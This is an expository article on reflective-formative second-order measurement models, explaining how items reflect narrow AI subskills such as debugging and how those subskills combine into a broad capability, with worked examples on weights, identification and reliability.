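# Broad AI capabilities as combinations of measured subskills: reflective-formative higher-order constructs

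## What does it mean to say that items reflect a skill and that skills form a capability?

A reflective-formative second-order construct measures something broad at two levels. At the lower level, results on test tasks serve as evidence of several narrow skills, and at the upper level those skills together make up a wider capability. The lower level comes from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) traces it to Charles Spearman's 1904 analysis of intelligence tests. The upper level came later, from sociologists and then marketing researchers, who found that Spearman's approach did not fit things like social status or population change. Both levels matter for AI because evaluators describe AI systems in broad words ("agentic", "scientific") but test them on narrow tasks.

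An evaluator who says "this model has strong agentic capability" means that the model is good at pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The evaluator can't observe this capability directly, only the model's results on items, which are single test tasks. One item might give the model a faulty program and check whether the repaired version runs correctly. From results on many such items, the evaluator infers a subskill, debugging, and from other items perhaps planning and information search. The evaluator then combines these subskills into one broad capability. Either step can fail on its own, because the items may be poor evidence of debugging, or they may be excellent evidence while the list of subskills omits much of what a reader understands by "agentic".

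(Since "model" can mean either the AI or the statistics, "system" below stands for the AI, and "measurement model" for the equations that connect scores with skills.)

### Constructs and latent variables

Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, define a construct as "a conceptual term used to describe a phenomenon of theoretical interest". They use "measure" to mean the observed score, not the test that produced it. They hold that the phenomenon is real, while the construct is a researcher's tool that later researchers may revise or drop. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capability as a construct because no one can measure it directly, unlike a person's height. A latent variable represents a construct in a statistical model, where it appears in the equations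 but has no column in the data.

### From skill to score

The reflective equation connects a latent variable with its items:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a system's score on item $i$, and $\eta$ (eta) is its level of the skill. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the expected change in the score for a one-unit rise in the skill. The error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affected the score, such as a lucky guess or an ambiguous instruction. The usual assumptions are that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the skill and to one another. For pass/fail items this linear equation is only an approximation. Item response theory, the standard method for such items, models the probability of a pass instead, with the arrow still running from the skill to the item.

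To say that items reflect a skill is to claim that the skill causes the scores on those items. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper on the psychometrics of personality-like traits, gives the example of a person's mathematical skill causing their answer to "Does two plus two equal four?" Bollen and Bauldry recommend checking such claims by imagining a change in either the cause or the effect and asking whether the other would change too. Suppose developers make a system better at tracing faults in code. Its scores on all the debugging items should rise. If someone instead leaks the answer to one item, the score on that item rises but the debugging skill stays the same. So causation seems to run from skill to score, at least for this subskill.

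Statisticians estimate loadings by comparing many test-takers, which in this case are AI systems. *AI Cartography* (2026), for example, fits measurement models of this family to the item responses of about 4,240 language models on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one of which has 11,864 items. A loading therefore describes how well an item separates the systems in some population, and it cannot be estimated from one system's results.

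### From components to construct

The formative equation turns the arrow round:

$$\eta = \sum_j \gamma_j x_j + \zeta$$

Now the $x_j$ are components, and the construct $\eta$ is on the left of the equation because it depends on them. The weight $\gamma_j$ is how much the construct changes when component $j$ increases by one unit and the other components stay fixed. The disturbance $\zeta$ (zeta) covers whatever else determines the construct. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupational prestige. The dependence runs from the components to status, so a pay rise raises a person's status, but higher status does not give them a degree.

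Edwards and Bagozzi point out a mistake in the way people usually describe this example. A person's schooling contributes to their status, but the years of schooling recorded on a form only reflect that schooling, sometimes inaccurately. The same correction applies to AI tests. Passing a debugging task reflects a skill, and that skill may well be part of agentic capability, but the pass itself is not. I think this is the best reason for having two levels.

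### What the direction of the arrow changes

If several items reflect one skill, their scores must rise and fall together. Because the errors are unrelated, the covariance of items $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j \mathrm{Var}(\eta)$, so two standardised items with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. With four items, the product of covariances $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$ must also equal $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$, since both equal $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4 \mathrm{Var}(\eta)^2$. The formative equation places no such constraints on its components, which may correlate positively, negatively or not at all.

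Bollen and Bauldry illustrate the difference between effects and causes of a construct with answers that 483 Americans gave to five health questions in 1991. Self-rated health and satisfaction with health correlated at 0.56, as two effects of one underlying perception should. Having seen a doctor in the past year correlated at 0.01 with a hospital stay or disability in the four years before that, and a hospital stay or disability in the past year correlated at −0.23 with one in those earlier years. A model that treated all five answers as effects of perceived health fitted badly. A model with the three medical events as causes and the two ratings as effects fitted well, although Bollen and Bauldry caution that other arrangements might fit just as well.

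Low correlations among items are evidence against a reflective reading, but high correlations are not evidence against a formative one, because components can move together for outside reasons. For example, a larger training run might improve both debugging and planning. A reflective reading also requires the items to correlate more strongly with one another than with unrelated items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* illustrates this with mathematics benchmarks. If two of them correlate no more strongly with each other than with a history quiz, they may measure only some general "benchmark performance". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to fifty-six benchmarks.

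The same algebra implies that items reflecting a skill can replace others of similar quality, so dropping a few mainly reduces precision. If the items' average correlation is 0.2, the common skill accounts for about 0.83 of the total's variance with twenty items and 0.79 with fifteen. Dropping a component, by contrast, changes what is being measured. In Bollen and Bauldry's example, social interaction is made up of time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers, and leaving out coworkers makes it a different quantity. *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008) quotes Bollen and Richard Lennox's earlier statement that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

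Dropping a subskill from a capability can change which system ranks higher. In a made-up case, system A scores 0.90 on debugging, 0.60 on planning and 0.30 on information search, and system B scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. With equal weights, B leads 0.65 to 0.60. Without information search, A leads 0.75 to 0.55. The ranking changes even if every score is accurate, because the two averages combine different sets of skills.

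Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, find the same contrast in two health questionnaires. The nine questions of the PHQ-9 are all meant to measure the severity of depression, which exists whether or not anyone asks about it. The EQ-5D has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and replacing one of them would change what "quality of life" means.

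The two equations also place error differently. In the reflective equation, error is in the items, so averaging over many items cancels much of it. In the formative equation, the error term $\zeta$ is in the construct, and adding more debugging tasks does not reduce it. Some researchers set $\zeta$ to zero, which makes the construct a composite, an exact weighted sum of its components. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against treating that exactness as accuracy. The sum is exact only given its inputs, so noise in the debugging score carries into the total even though the equation has no term for it.

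### Causes and constituents

The word "formative" covers two relations, causation and definition, that share little except the direction of the arrow. Time since the last meal causes hunger, which is a separate state that has other causes and can be assessed independently, for instance by asking the person. Population change is defined as births minus deaths plus net migration, so these components do not cause it, and they leave nothing for a disturbance term to explain. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, which gives both examples, calls the second relation an accounting identity. Edwards and Bagozzi's principle is that a cause and its effect must be distinct things, so where they are not, the relation is a matter of definition.

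The distinction between causes and composites affects how to interpret the weights. For Bollen and Bauldry, the weight of a cause is the size of a real effect, and it should stay stable whichever outcome of the construct a researcher examines. The weights in a composite are chosen for convenience and may reasonably change with the purpose. Classifying a construct can be hard. For example, Bollen and Bauldry count education, income and occupational prestige as causes of socioeconomic status, but *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* denies that the relation is causal.

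The test of whether subskills constitute a broad AI capability is whether the term refers to anything more once those subskills are fixed. One candidate is success on long real-world projects, but an evaluator can observe that separately and measure it with its own items. That makes it a criterion (an outcome outside the test battery that a score should predict), not the sum of the subskills. Where "agentic capability" is a cover term for debugging, planning, information search and similar skills, those skills seem to constitute it. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* notes that researchers usually think of abilities as existing in nature, in contrast to concepts that people design for a purpose. The word "capability" therefore suggests something that exists in nature, even when the score represents a concept that people designed.

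Agentic capability is less clearly defined than population change. Births, deaths and migration are all counted in people, and nobody argues that a death should count for more than a birth. Debugging and planning scores may both be percentages, but a percentage depends on how hard the chosen tasks were, so a point on one is not equivalent to a point on the other. Demographers also know that births, deaths and migration are the only components of population change, while no one can yet claim to have a complete list of agentic subskills. In both respects, agentic capability is more like socioeconomic status, and some methodologists would abandon formed constructs of that type altogether.

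### The running example

Suppose that twenty debugging items reflect a debugging subskill, and that planning and information search each have items of their own. The three subskills then form agentic capability, $C$:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}\eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$$C = \gamma_1\eta_1 + \gamma_2\eta_2 + \gamma_3\eta_3$$

The first line holds for every item $i$ of every subskill $j$. The second line has no disturbance term $\zeta$, consistent with the constitutive reading. The model is reflective at the lower level and formative at the higher level, which makes it Type II of the four types that come from choosing one of these two directions at each level.

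A model in which items reflect skills and skills form a capability differs from the shortcut of treating every item as a direct reflection of agentic capability. Edwards and Bagozzi describe that shortcut in research on job satisfaction, where researchers ask about particular aspects of a job and treat the answers as reflections of overall satisfaction. They argue that each answer more plausibly reflects satisfaction with one aspect, and that those separate satisfactions shape the overall attitude.

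Scores from many systems could refute the first line of the example, for instance if the twenty debugging items turned out to be nearly uncorrelated. Correlations cannot show whether information search belongs in $C$, so a critic of the second line has to argue about the meaning of "agentic" and the reasons for the weights.

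## What are the four ways to build a two-level construct?

Agentic capability in the running example is reflective at the lower level and formative at the upper one. Three other arrangements are possible, and the choice affects which measures an evaluator may drop and what they can infer from correlations between subskills. Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) describe all four in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification* and give criteria for telling reflective from formative measurement. They wrote for marketing researchers, but the types apply in other fields. *Higher-order Models*, a documentation page for the statistics program SmartPLS, still lists the same four.

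### From an upper-level distinction to four types

An older classification, from *Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs* (Law, Wong and Mobley, 1998), covers only the upper level. It sorts broad constructs by how they relate to their dimensions, which correspond to subskills here. In the latent model, the construct exists at a deeper level than its dimensions. Someone who thinks one reasoning ability lies behind a system's results in both mathematics and law is using this model. In the aggregate model, the construct is an algebraic function of its dimensions. An evaluator who adds a mathematics score to a law score and calls the sum "professional knowledge" has built an aggregate.

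Law and colleagues also describe a profile model, in which the construct consists of distinct combinations of characteristics. An evaluator might sort AI systems into "strong coder, weak researcher" and "strong researcher, weak coder" rather than place them on a scale from less to more. A list of subskill scores alone is not a construct of this kind, because it doesn't assign systems to categories.

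Jarvis and colleagues also distinguish constructs at the lower level, where items either reflect or form each dimension. This splits the latent model into Types I and III and the aggregate model into Types II and IV. The first word in each type's name describes the lower level, and the second describes the upper. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, not classifications of published tests.

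| Type | Items and subskills | Subskills and broad capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, reflective-reflective | Items reflect each subskill | Subskills reflect the capability | Algebra, geometry and probability problems each reflect a subskill, and one mathematical ability lies behind all three |
| II, reflective-formative | Items reflect each subskill | Subskills form the capability | Debugging, planning and information-search tasks each reflect a subskill, and the three subskills make up agentic capability |
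| III, formative-reflective | Items form each subskill | Subskills reflect the capability | Spreadsheet, email and calendar tasks make up office skill, search and form-filling tasks make up web skill, and one computer-use ability lies behind both |
| IV, formative-formative | Items form each subskill | Subskills form the capability | Drafting, case search and contract review make up legal usefulness, bookkeeping and tax filing make up accounting usefulness, and the two make up workplace usefulness |

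Type II is easy to confuse with a formative construct that has only one level. Petter, Straub and Rai (2007) illustrate the difference with company performance in *Specifying Formative Constructs in Information Systems Research*. A researcher who takes one measure each of productivity, profitability and market share has a single-level formative construct. If the researcher instead uses several items that reflect each component, the construct has two levels and is Type II. An evaluator with only one debugging task is in the same position as the researcher with one measure per component, and can't separate a system's debugging skill from the peculiarities of that task.

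Type III is the hardest to make sense of. If office skill is only a weighted sum of spreadsheet, email and calendar results, then a general computer-use ability can raise office skill only by raising at least one of those results. The general ability could affect office skill directly only if something besides the three results also helped determine office skill.

Researchers disagree more generally about models with reflective upper levels. A 2013 proposal called for abandoning such models as misleading or meaningless. Temme and Diamantopoulos (2016) replied in *Higher-order models with reflective indicators* that researchers should keep them, and that a finding isn't suspect merely because it relies on one.

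### Applying the criteria at each level

The criteria of Jarvis and colleagues come down to four questions about a construct and its measures:

1. Direction of causality: does a change in the construct change the measures, or does a change in a measure change the construct?
2. Interchangeability: could a researcher swap or drop a measure without changing what the construct means?
3. Covariation: must the measures rise and fall together?
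4. Shared causes and consequences: do the same things influence all the measures, and do the measures have the same effects?

In a reflective construct, the construct changes the measures, and the other three answers are yes. In a formative construct, the measures change the construct, and none of the other three answers has to be yes. In the blog series *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, Jarvis gives a case where formative measures may even exclude one another. An insurance agent may contact a customer to sell more of the current policy, to offer a different one, or to urge the customer to keep things as they are. All three belong to "sales contact", though no agent would try to do all three.

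A two-level construct requires asking these questions twice, first with the items as the measures and the subskill as the construct, then with the subskills as the measures and the broad capability as the construct.

For the twenty debugging items, the first three answers support a reflective model, because one skill drives all twenty scores and comparable tasks can replace one another.

The question about shared causes needs more care. Suppose that ten of the tasks are in Python and ten are in Rust, a less common language. Extra Rust code in the training data might raise only the Rust scores, and only those scores might predict how useful the system is to a team that works in Rust. The evaluator would then have two subskills and should give each its own items. If nothing like this happens, all four answers are reflective.

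At the upper level, the measures are debugging, planning and information search. The running example defines agentic capability as the combination of these three subskills, so an improvement in information search raises it. Agentic capability doesn't exist separately from the subskills, so it has no influence of its own on information search. The subskills are not interchangeable, since leaving out information search reversed the ranking of systems A and B. They also need not correlate, because a system can search well and debug badly without contradicting the definition.

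The subskills also have different causes and consequences. Access to a better search engine would help a system find documents but do little to help it fix faulty code. Weak debugging could ruin a software project that weak information search would hardly affect. So the answers for the upper level are all formative, and combining a formative upper level with a reflective lower level gives Type II.

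The upper-level answers depend on how the construct is defined. Jarvis makes the same point about job satisfaction: a researcher who defines it as an overall attitude should measure it reflectively, with statements such as "I like my job", while one who defines it as a composite of attitudes to things such as pay, hours and coworkers should measure it formatively. Likewise, an evaluator could define agentic capability as a general capacity for pursuing goals that shows up in debugging, planning and information search. That definition would change the answer about causality, and therefore the type, but whether AI systems have such a capacity would remain an open question.

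The answers to the four questions sometimes conflict. Jarvis thinks this usually means that the researcher has not defined the construct well enough, and recommends going back to the definition. That seems right for a term like "agentic". An evaluator might count planning as one part of agentic capability and also believe that planning drives success at debugging and information search. Their answers will conflict until they decide whether "agentic capability" means planning or the whole set of skills.

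Covariation is the least reliable evidence of the four. Petter and colleagues warn that poorly made reflective items may fail to correlate, and that a researcher could mistake them for a formative set. If the twenty debugging items turned out to be uncorrelated, faulty tasks would be a likelier explanation than debugging being a formed construct. The question about consequences may deserve more attention than it usually gets. Franke and colleagues argue that nobody can justify treating a construct as formative without considering the outcomes it is supposed to affect.

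### What happens when researchers choose wrongly

Jarvis and her colleagues reviewed all 1,192 multi-item constructs that four leading marketing journals published between 1977 and 2000. They judged that almost 30 percent had the wrong measurement model. In the vast majority of those cases, the researchers had defined the construct as formative but modelled it as reflective. Petter and colleagues report the rate as 29 percent of studies rather than of constructs. The two rates aren't interchangeable, because one study can contain many constructs.

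Another team might also have got a different rate by reading the vague definitions differently. Reviews in neighbouring fields at least agree in direction. Petter and colleagues reviewed three years of two information-systems journals and found misspecified formative constructs in "a significant number of articles". Podsakoff, Shen and Podsakoff assessed 257 constructs in business strategy research and concluded that formative measurement suits many of the important ones better. The marketing and strategy reviews are not fully independent, since Philip Podsakoff worked on both.

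The clearest damage happens when a researcher selects measures. Cronbach's alpha is a statistic for how consistently a set of measures hangs together. For $k$ standardised measures with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

Suppose debugging and planning correlate at 0.7 across systems, and information search correlates with each of them at 0.1. Alpha for the three is 0.56, below the customary threshold of 0.70. Without information search it is 0.82. A researcher who followed the usual routine for reflective scales would delete information search and report an agentic score that has a higher alpha but no longer covers that skill. Jarvis recommends test-retest reliability for formative measures instead. For an AI system, that means rerunning the whole battery and checking whether the scores are the same.

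It is harder to say how much a wrong model distorts estimates of a construct's effects. Jarvis and colleagues studied this with Monte Carlo simulations. They generated data from a model with known values, fitted a wrong model to the data, and compared its estimates with those values. The true model had a construct with four formative components, each with a weight of 1. The components correlated at 0.10, 0.40 or 0.70 across versions. In some versions the construct only influenced other constructs, and in others something also influenced it. The wrong model treated the four components as effects of the construct.

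In a summary of these simulations and a 2005 follow-up, Jarvis reports that the estimated effects were off by as much as 555 percent. They were too high or too low depending on the construct's place in the model. Standard fit statistics could also be misleading, and in some conditions the analysis missed a real effect 19 percent of the time.

Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas, in *Revisiting Bias Due to Construct Misspecification*, object that these figures reflect differences in units rather than error. A latent variable has no natural unit, so researchers must choose one, usually by fixing a loading or the variable's variance at 1. They generated 100,000 observations and fitted the correct model under 18 combinations of units. The estimated effect ranged from 0.220 to 4.218, but the standardized effect was 0.630 every time and the model's fit never changed. An estimate can therefore be far from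 the value used to generate the data even when the model is correct.

A rough calculation suggests that differences in units could explain much of the 555 percent. In the version where the components correlate at 0.10, Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas calculate that the formed construct has a variance of 5.70, or a standard deviation of about 2.39. If a researcher instead models the components as effects and fixes one loading at 1, the construct's variance can't exceed that component's variance, which is 1. An effect of the same strength then needs a coefficient at least 2.39 times as large, so a true value of 0.30 becomes 0.72 or more. If the construct's variance were only 0.10, the covariance between any two components, the coefficient would be about 7.5 times as large.

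Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas also question how realistic the simulated data were. Jarvis and colleagues had intended error to account for 32 percent of the variance in the measures, the average in marketing studies. The recalculated share was between 15 and 34 percent for most groups of measures and about 75 percent for one. Jarvis and colleagues answered in the same issue with *The Negative Consequences of Measurement Model Misspecification* (2012).

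The objection about units seems strong enough that nobody should quote 555 percent as the typical error from a wrong model. But it doesn't apply to deleted components, because information search would disappear from the agentic score whatever units the researcher chose. An AI evaluator is more likely to make the mistake of deleting a component, since it requires no statistical model of outcomes.

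### What each type implies for the correlations

In Type I, the broad capability $C$ causes each subskill, so every subskill has a reflective equation of its own:

$$\eta_j = \beta_j C + \zeta_j$$

The second-order loading $\beta_j$ is the strength with which the capability shows in subskill $j$, and $\zeta_j$ is whatever is specific to that subskill. Suppose that all the variables are standardised and that the specific parts are unrelated to $C$ and to one another. The correlation between subskills $j$ and $k$ must then be the product of their loadings:

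$$\rho_{jk} = \beta_j \beta_k$$

A single factor with three subskills has three loadings and three correlations to fit, so the loadings can match the correlations exactly. If debugging and planning correlate at 0.56, debugging and information search at 0.48, and planning and information search at 0.42, the squared loading of debugging is $0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$. Its loading is therefore 0.8, and the other two are 0.7 and 0.6. Correlations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would also fit exactly, with loadings of about 0.77, 0.39 and 0.26. The fit of a single agentic factor to three subskills is therefore not evidence that the factor exists.

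A few sets of three correlations do rule out Type I. For example, if debugging correlates 0.7 and 0.6 with the other two subskills, and those two correlate 0.3 with each other, debugging's squared loading would be 1.4 and its specific variance would have to be negative. One negative correlation alongside two positive ones also rules out Type I. But these are extreme cases, and avoiding them is weak evidence for a common cause.

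With four subskills there are six correlations and still only four loadings, so the data can contradict the model. As with four items of one skill, the products of opposite pairs must agree:

$$\rho_{12}\rho_{34} = \rho_{13}\rho_{24} = \rho_{14}\rho_{23}$$

If tool use is added as a fourth subskill with a loading of 0.5, Type I predicts that it correlates with debugging, planning and information search at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The four subskills can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives 0.168 each time. If tool use and information search correlated at 0.60 instead, the product that includes their correlation would be 0.336 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and a single common cause could not explain the pattern. Perhaps tool use and information search share some ability that the other subskills don't need.

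Random error in the subskill scores does not by itself spoil this test. It lowers the correlations by a separate factor for each subskill, as a smaller loading would, so the three products still agree. Shared error is more of a problem. If the evaluator runs the information-search and tool-use tasks through the same unreliable browser software, the software's failures will lower both scores together and mimic a shared ability.

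The number of systems also matters. If thirty systems are treated as a random sample, an observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with true values from about 0.25 to 0.77, so differences between the products would have to be large to be detectable. Systems from the same developer are not independent cases, so even the random-sample assumption is doubtful.

Jarvis holds that the choice between reflective and formative measurement should never be an "empirical question", and criticises researchers who base it on fit statistics. She is right that good fit can't establish a type. But choosing Type I on theoretical grounds implies a prediction about the correlations between subskills, and if four subskills clearly violate it, the theory needs revising. A violation doesn't establish Type II either, because the subskills might reflect two common causes instead of one.

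Type II with weights set in advance is compatible with any pattern of correlations among the subskills, including those that Type I rules out. An evaluator whose four subskill scores satisfy the Type I equation may therefore still define the capability as their sum. Estimating the weights from data, however, requires outcomes outside the sum.

The correlations do affect how well the total predicts each subskill. With three standardised subskills, equal weights and the same correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the total accounts for a share $(1 + 2\rho)/3$ of the variance in each subskill. At a correlation of 0.7 the share is 80 percent, so a reader who knows a system's agentic score can guess its debugging score fairly well. At 0.1 the share is 40 percent, and two systems with the same total may have very different subskill scores. Both totals are legitimate Type II scores, but the second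 is a much poorer substitute for the individual subskill scores.

For Type III, the products of opposite pairs must agree across the formed subskills, as in Type I, but the items within a subskill may correlate in any way. Type IV with set weights restricts nothing at either level. Type II still restricts the items, because its lower level is reflective. Take two debugging items, 1 and 2, and two planning items, 3 and 4. If debugging items are related to planning items only through the two subskills, their covariances must satisfy

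$$\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} = \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$$

The remaining product, $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$, pairs items from the same subskill and should be larger. Dividing either of the equal products by it gives the squared correlation between debugging and planning, without the noise in single items. For example, suppose the standardised loadings are 0.7 and 0.6 for debugging and 0.8 and 0.5 for planning, and the correlation between the subskills is 0.4. The equal products are then about 0.027 and the remaining one is 0.168, which gives a ratio of 0.16, the square of 0.4. If the two products that should match clearly differ, one of the planning tasks may also require debugging, and the evaluator has to rewrite it or count it towards both subskills.

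## How are the weights, scores and errors worked out?

If an evaluator sets the weights in advance, a Type II score takes only arithmetic. Estimating the weights from data is harder, because it requires outcomes that the score does not contain. The full model for the running example shows where those outcomes enter:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{ij}\eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$$C = \gamma_1\eta_1 + \gamma_2\eta_2 + \gamma_3\eta_3 + \zeta$$

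$$y_k = \beta_k C + \delta_k$$

The first two lines are the running example's equations, with the disturbance $\zeta$ back in the second for now because it causes part of the difficulty. The third line adds outcomes $y_k$ from outside the test battery that agentic capability should affect. For instance, $y_1$ might be the share of week-long software projects that a system finishes unaided, and $y_2$ might be clients' ratings of its work on other projects. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the size of the effect, and $\delta_k$ is everything else that influences the outcome.

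### Why the weights need outcomes

Once the evaluator has chosen a unit for each subskill, the covariances among three or more of its items are normally enough to determine the loadings. They cannot determine the weights in the combining equation, because $C$ has no column in the data. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 imply exactly the same correlations among the items as weights of 5, 1 and 0, so test results cannot be used to choose between them, however many there are. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* calls such a model under-identified, meaning that several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. A just-identified model has one solution but fits perfectly whatever the data are, so only an over-identified model can be tested.

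One outcome solves half of the problem. Setting $\beta_1$ to 1 gives $C$ the same unit as the outcome, and substituting the second equation into the third then gives

$$y_1 = \gamma_1\eta_1 + \gamma_2\eta_2 + \gamma_3\eta_3 + (\zeta + \delta_1)$$

This is an ordinary regression, so its coefficients are the weights. But Bollen and Bauldry show that the data determine only the variance of the sum $\zeta + \delta_1$, not the variance of each part. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 and the subskills explain 0.4 of it. The other 0.6 might come from an ingredient of agentic capability that the battery doesn't measure, from luck in the projects, or from any mixture of the two.

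A second outcome makes it possible to separate the variance of $\zeta$ from the error variance. Suppose $y_2$ also has a variance of 1, the subskills explain 0.4 of it too, and $C$ affects both outcomes equally. If the two outcomes have a covariance of 0.5, the variance of $C$ must also be 0.5. The subskills account for 0.4 of that, which leaves 0.1 for $\zeta$. The other 0.5 of each outcome's variance is error.

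Methodologists call this arrangement a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". With three components and two outcomes, the outcomes contribute nine variances and covariances, and there are seven unknowns to estimate from them. That leaves two degrees of freedom for testing how well the model fits. In Bollen and Bauldry's health survey, which has the same structure, the fit was good (chi-square = 1.66, p = 0.44).

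*Two Rules of Identification for Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Davis, 2009) calls the requirement of at least two effects the "2+ emitted paths rule". The rule is necessary but not sufficient, because the two outcomes must also have unrelated errors and neither may influence the other directly. If the same client judged both kinds of project, that client's leniency would raise both outcomes together, and the model would count the leniency as part of $\zeta$. The fit would be the same either way, so the evaluator has to rule this out when choosing the outcomes.

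The two leftover pieces of information make it possible to test whether one total can stand in for the three subskills. If it can, the subskills must correlate with both outcomes in the same proportions. For example, if debugging, planning and information search correlate with the first outcome at 0.40, 0.36 and 0.20, their correlations with the second might be 0.30, 0.27 and 0.15. If they were instead 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, no single set of weights would work for both outcomes, and the weights would depend on which outcome the evaluator picked.

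With $\zeta$ set to zero, as in the constitutive reading of agentic capability, one outcome is enough to fix the weights, apart from the choice of unit. The model is then just-identified, so testing it still requires a second outcome.

### Weights fixed in advance

An evaluator who fixes the weights needs no outcome data. They first score each subskill from its own items, either as the share of tasks passed or as an estimate that uses the loadings. They then put the subskill scores on a common scale, multiply each by its weight and add the results.

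Skipping the middle step, dividing each score by its standard deviation, changes how much each subskill influences the total. Suppose debugging scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across systems and planning scores have one of 5. In a plain average of three percentages, a system that is one standard deviation better at debugging gains 6.7 points, while one that is equally far ahead at planning gains 1.7. Debugging therefore has four times the influence, even though the weights are nominally equal. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference. However, it also makes the total depend on which systems are in the comparison group, so a system's score can change when another system is added.

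The weights can come from a committee, a convention such as equal weighting, or experts who compare the components two at a time. Bollen and Bauldry note that fixing the weights is convenient because the remaining weights stay the same if the evaluator adds or removes a component. Weights estimated from data usually shift when the components change.

### How much error reaches the total

A total score contains random error from its subskill scores, even when the weights are fixed. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across systems that does not come from random error. For example, three standardised subskill scores, each with a variance of 1, might have reliabilities of 0.9 for debugging, 0.8 for planning and 0.6 for information search. In this example, every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.3, and the weights are equal.

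The variance of the sum is the three variances plus twice the three covariances, or $3 + 2(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 4.8$. The error variances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the errors are unrelated, they add up to 0.7, so the reliability of the total is

$$1 - \frac{0.7}{4.8} = 0.854$$

For any weights $w_j$, subskill scores $S_j$ and subskill reliabilities $\mathrm{rel}_j$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{rel}_C = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^2\,(1 - \mathrm{rel}_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j w_j S_j\right)}$$

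Cronbach's alpha for the same three scores is 0.56, but alpha is the wrong figure here. It measures how strongly the subskills correlate with one another, and for a formed construct that does not show how much random error the scores contain.

A reliability of 0.854 still allows sizeable errors in the scores of individual systems. The random error in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.146}$, or 0.38 of the total's own standard deviation. The error in a difference between two systems is $\sqrt 2$ times as large, or 0.54. Noise alone would therefore make the scores of two equally capable systems differ by up to about 1.06 standard deviations in 95 percent of comparisons.

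More testing would help most for information search, which supplies 0.4 of the 0.7 units of error. Doubling its number of tasks, with new tasks as good as the old ones, would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and the total's to 0.89. Doubling the debugging tasks would bring the total only to 0.865. The total's reliability also depends on the weights. It falls to 0.79 if information search, the worst-measured subskill, gets twice the weight of each of the other two, and rises to 0.89 if debugging does.

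These figures assume that the errors are unrelated. If planning and information search use the same unreliable browser and their errors have a covariance of 0.1, the error variance rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the reliability falls to 0.81. Reliability does not cover every source of uncertainty. Kruasom lists the weighting process, omitted components and the total's relation to other variables as other places to look for it.

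### Fitting all the covariances at once

The older way to estimate weights is covariance-based structural equation modelling, in programs such as LISREL and AMOS. The method starts from the covariances that the equations imply. With standardised subskills, for example, the covariance between a debugging item and the first outcome should be

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{i1}, y_1) = \lambda_{i1}\,\beta_1\,(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2\rho_{12} + \gamma_3\rho_{13})$$

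Each pair of measured variables has one such expression. The program searches for the parameter values that bring these expressions as close as possible to the observed covariances, and a chi-square test then assesses the remaining gap. This method can handle formed constructs as long as the model is identified, although some researchers believe it cannot.

The method has two advantages over working with ready-made scores. The subskills stay latent, so the item errors don't carry over into the weights, and the program estimates everything together. Its disadvantage is that it needs data on many systems. With twenty items per subskill and two outcomes, there are 62 measured variables, which give 1,953 variances and covariances for estimating 130 unknowns. But if there are no more systems than variables, the observed covariance matrix is singular and the usual chi-square test is undefined.

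An evaluator with fewer systems can enter the three subskill scores instead of the sixty items and fix each score's error variance from its reliability. Five variables then give 15 variances and covariances for 13 unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom, as before. This model is much smaller, but it assumes that the items measure their subskills properly, which has to be checked separately.

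### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) is the usual method for Type II constructs in business research. It represents every construct, reflective or formative, as a weighted sum of its measures. The program starts with rough weights, computes scores, revises each construct's weights according to how its measures relate to the neighbouring constructs, and repeats until the weights barely change. Mode A bases each measure's weight on its own correlation with the neighbouring constructs, while Mode B takes the weights from a regression on all the construct's measures together.

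A broad construct has no measures of its own, so researchers have to supply them. The oldest method, called repeated indicators, uses each item twice. The twenty debugging items measure debugging, the other forty measure their own subskills, and all sixty together also measure agentic capability.

The agentic capability score is a weighted sum of the same items that make up the three subskill scores, so the subskill scores reproduce it almost exactly. This creates a problem when a researcher wants to know whether something outside the model, such as the computing power used in training, affects agentic capability. A regression of agentic capability on the subskills and computing power leaves almost no variance for computing power to explain, so its coefficient comes out near zero even if computing power has an effect.

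If the subskills constitute the capability, compute can raise it only by raising the subskills. The coefficient on compute should therefore be zero once the subskills are held fixed, but that zero isn't evidence that compute doesn't matter.

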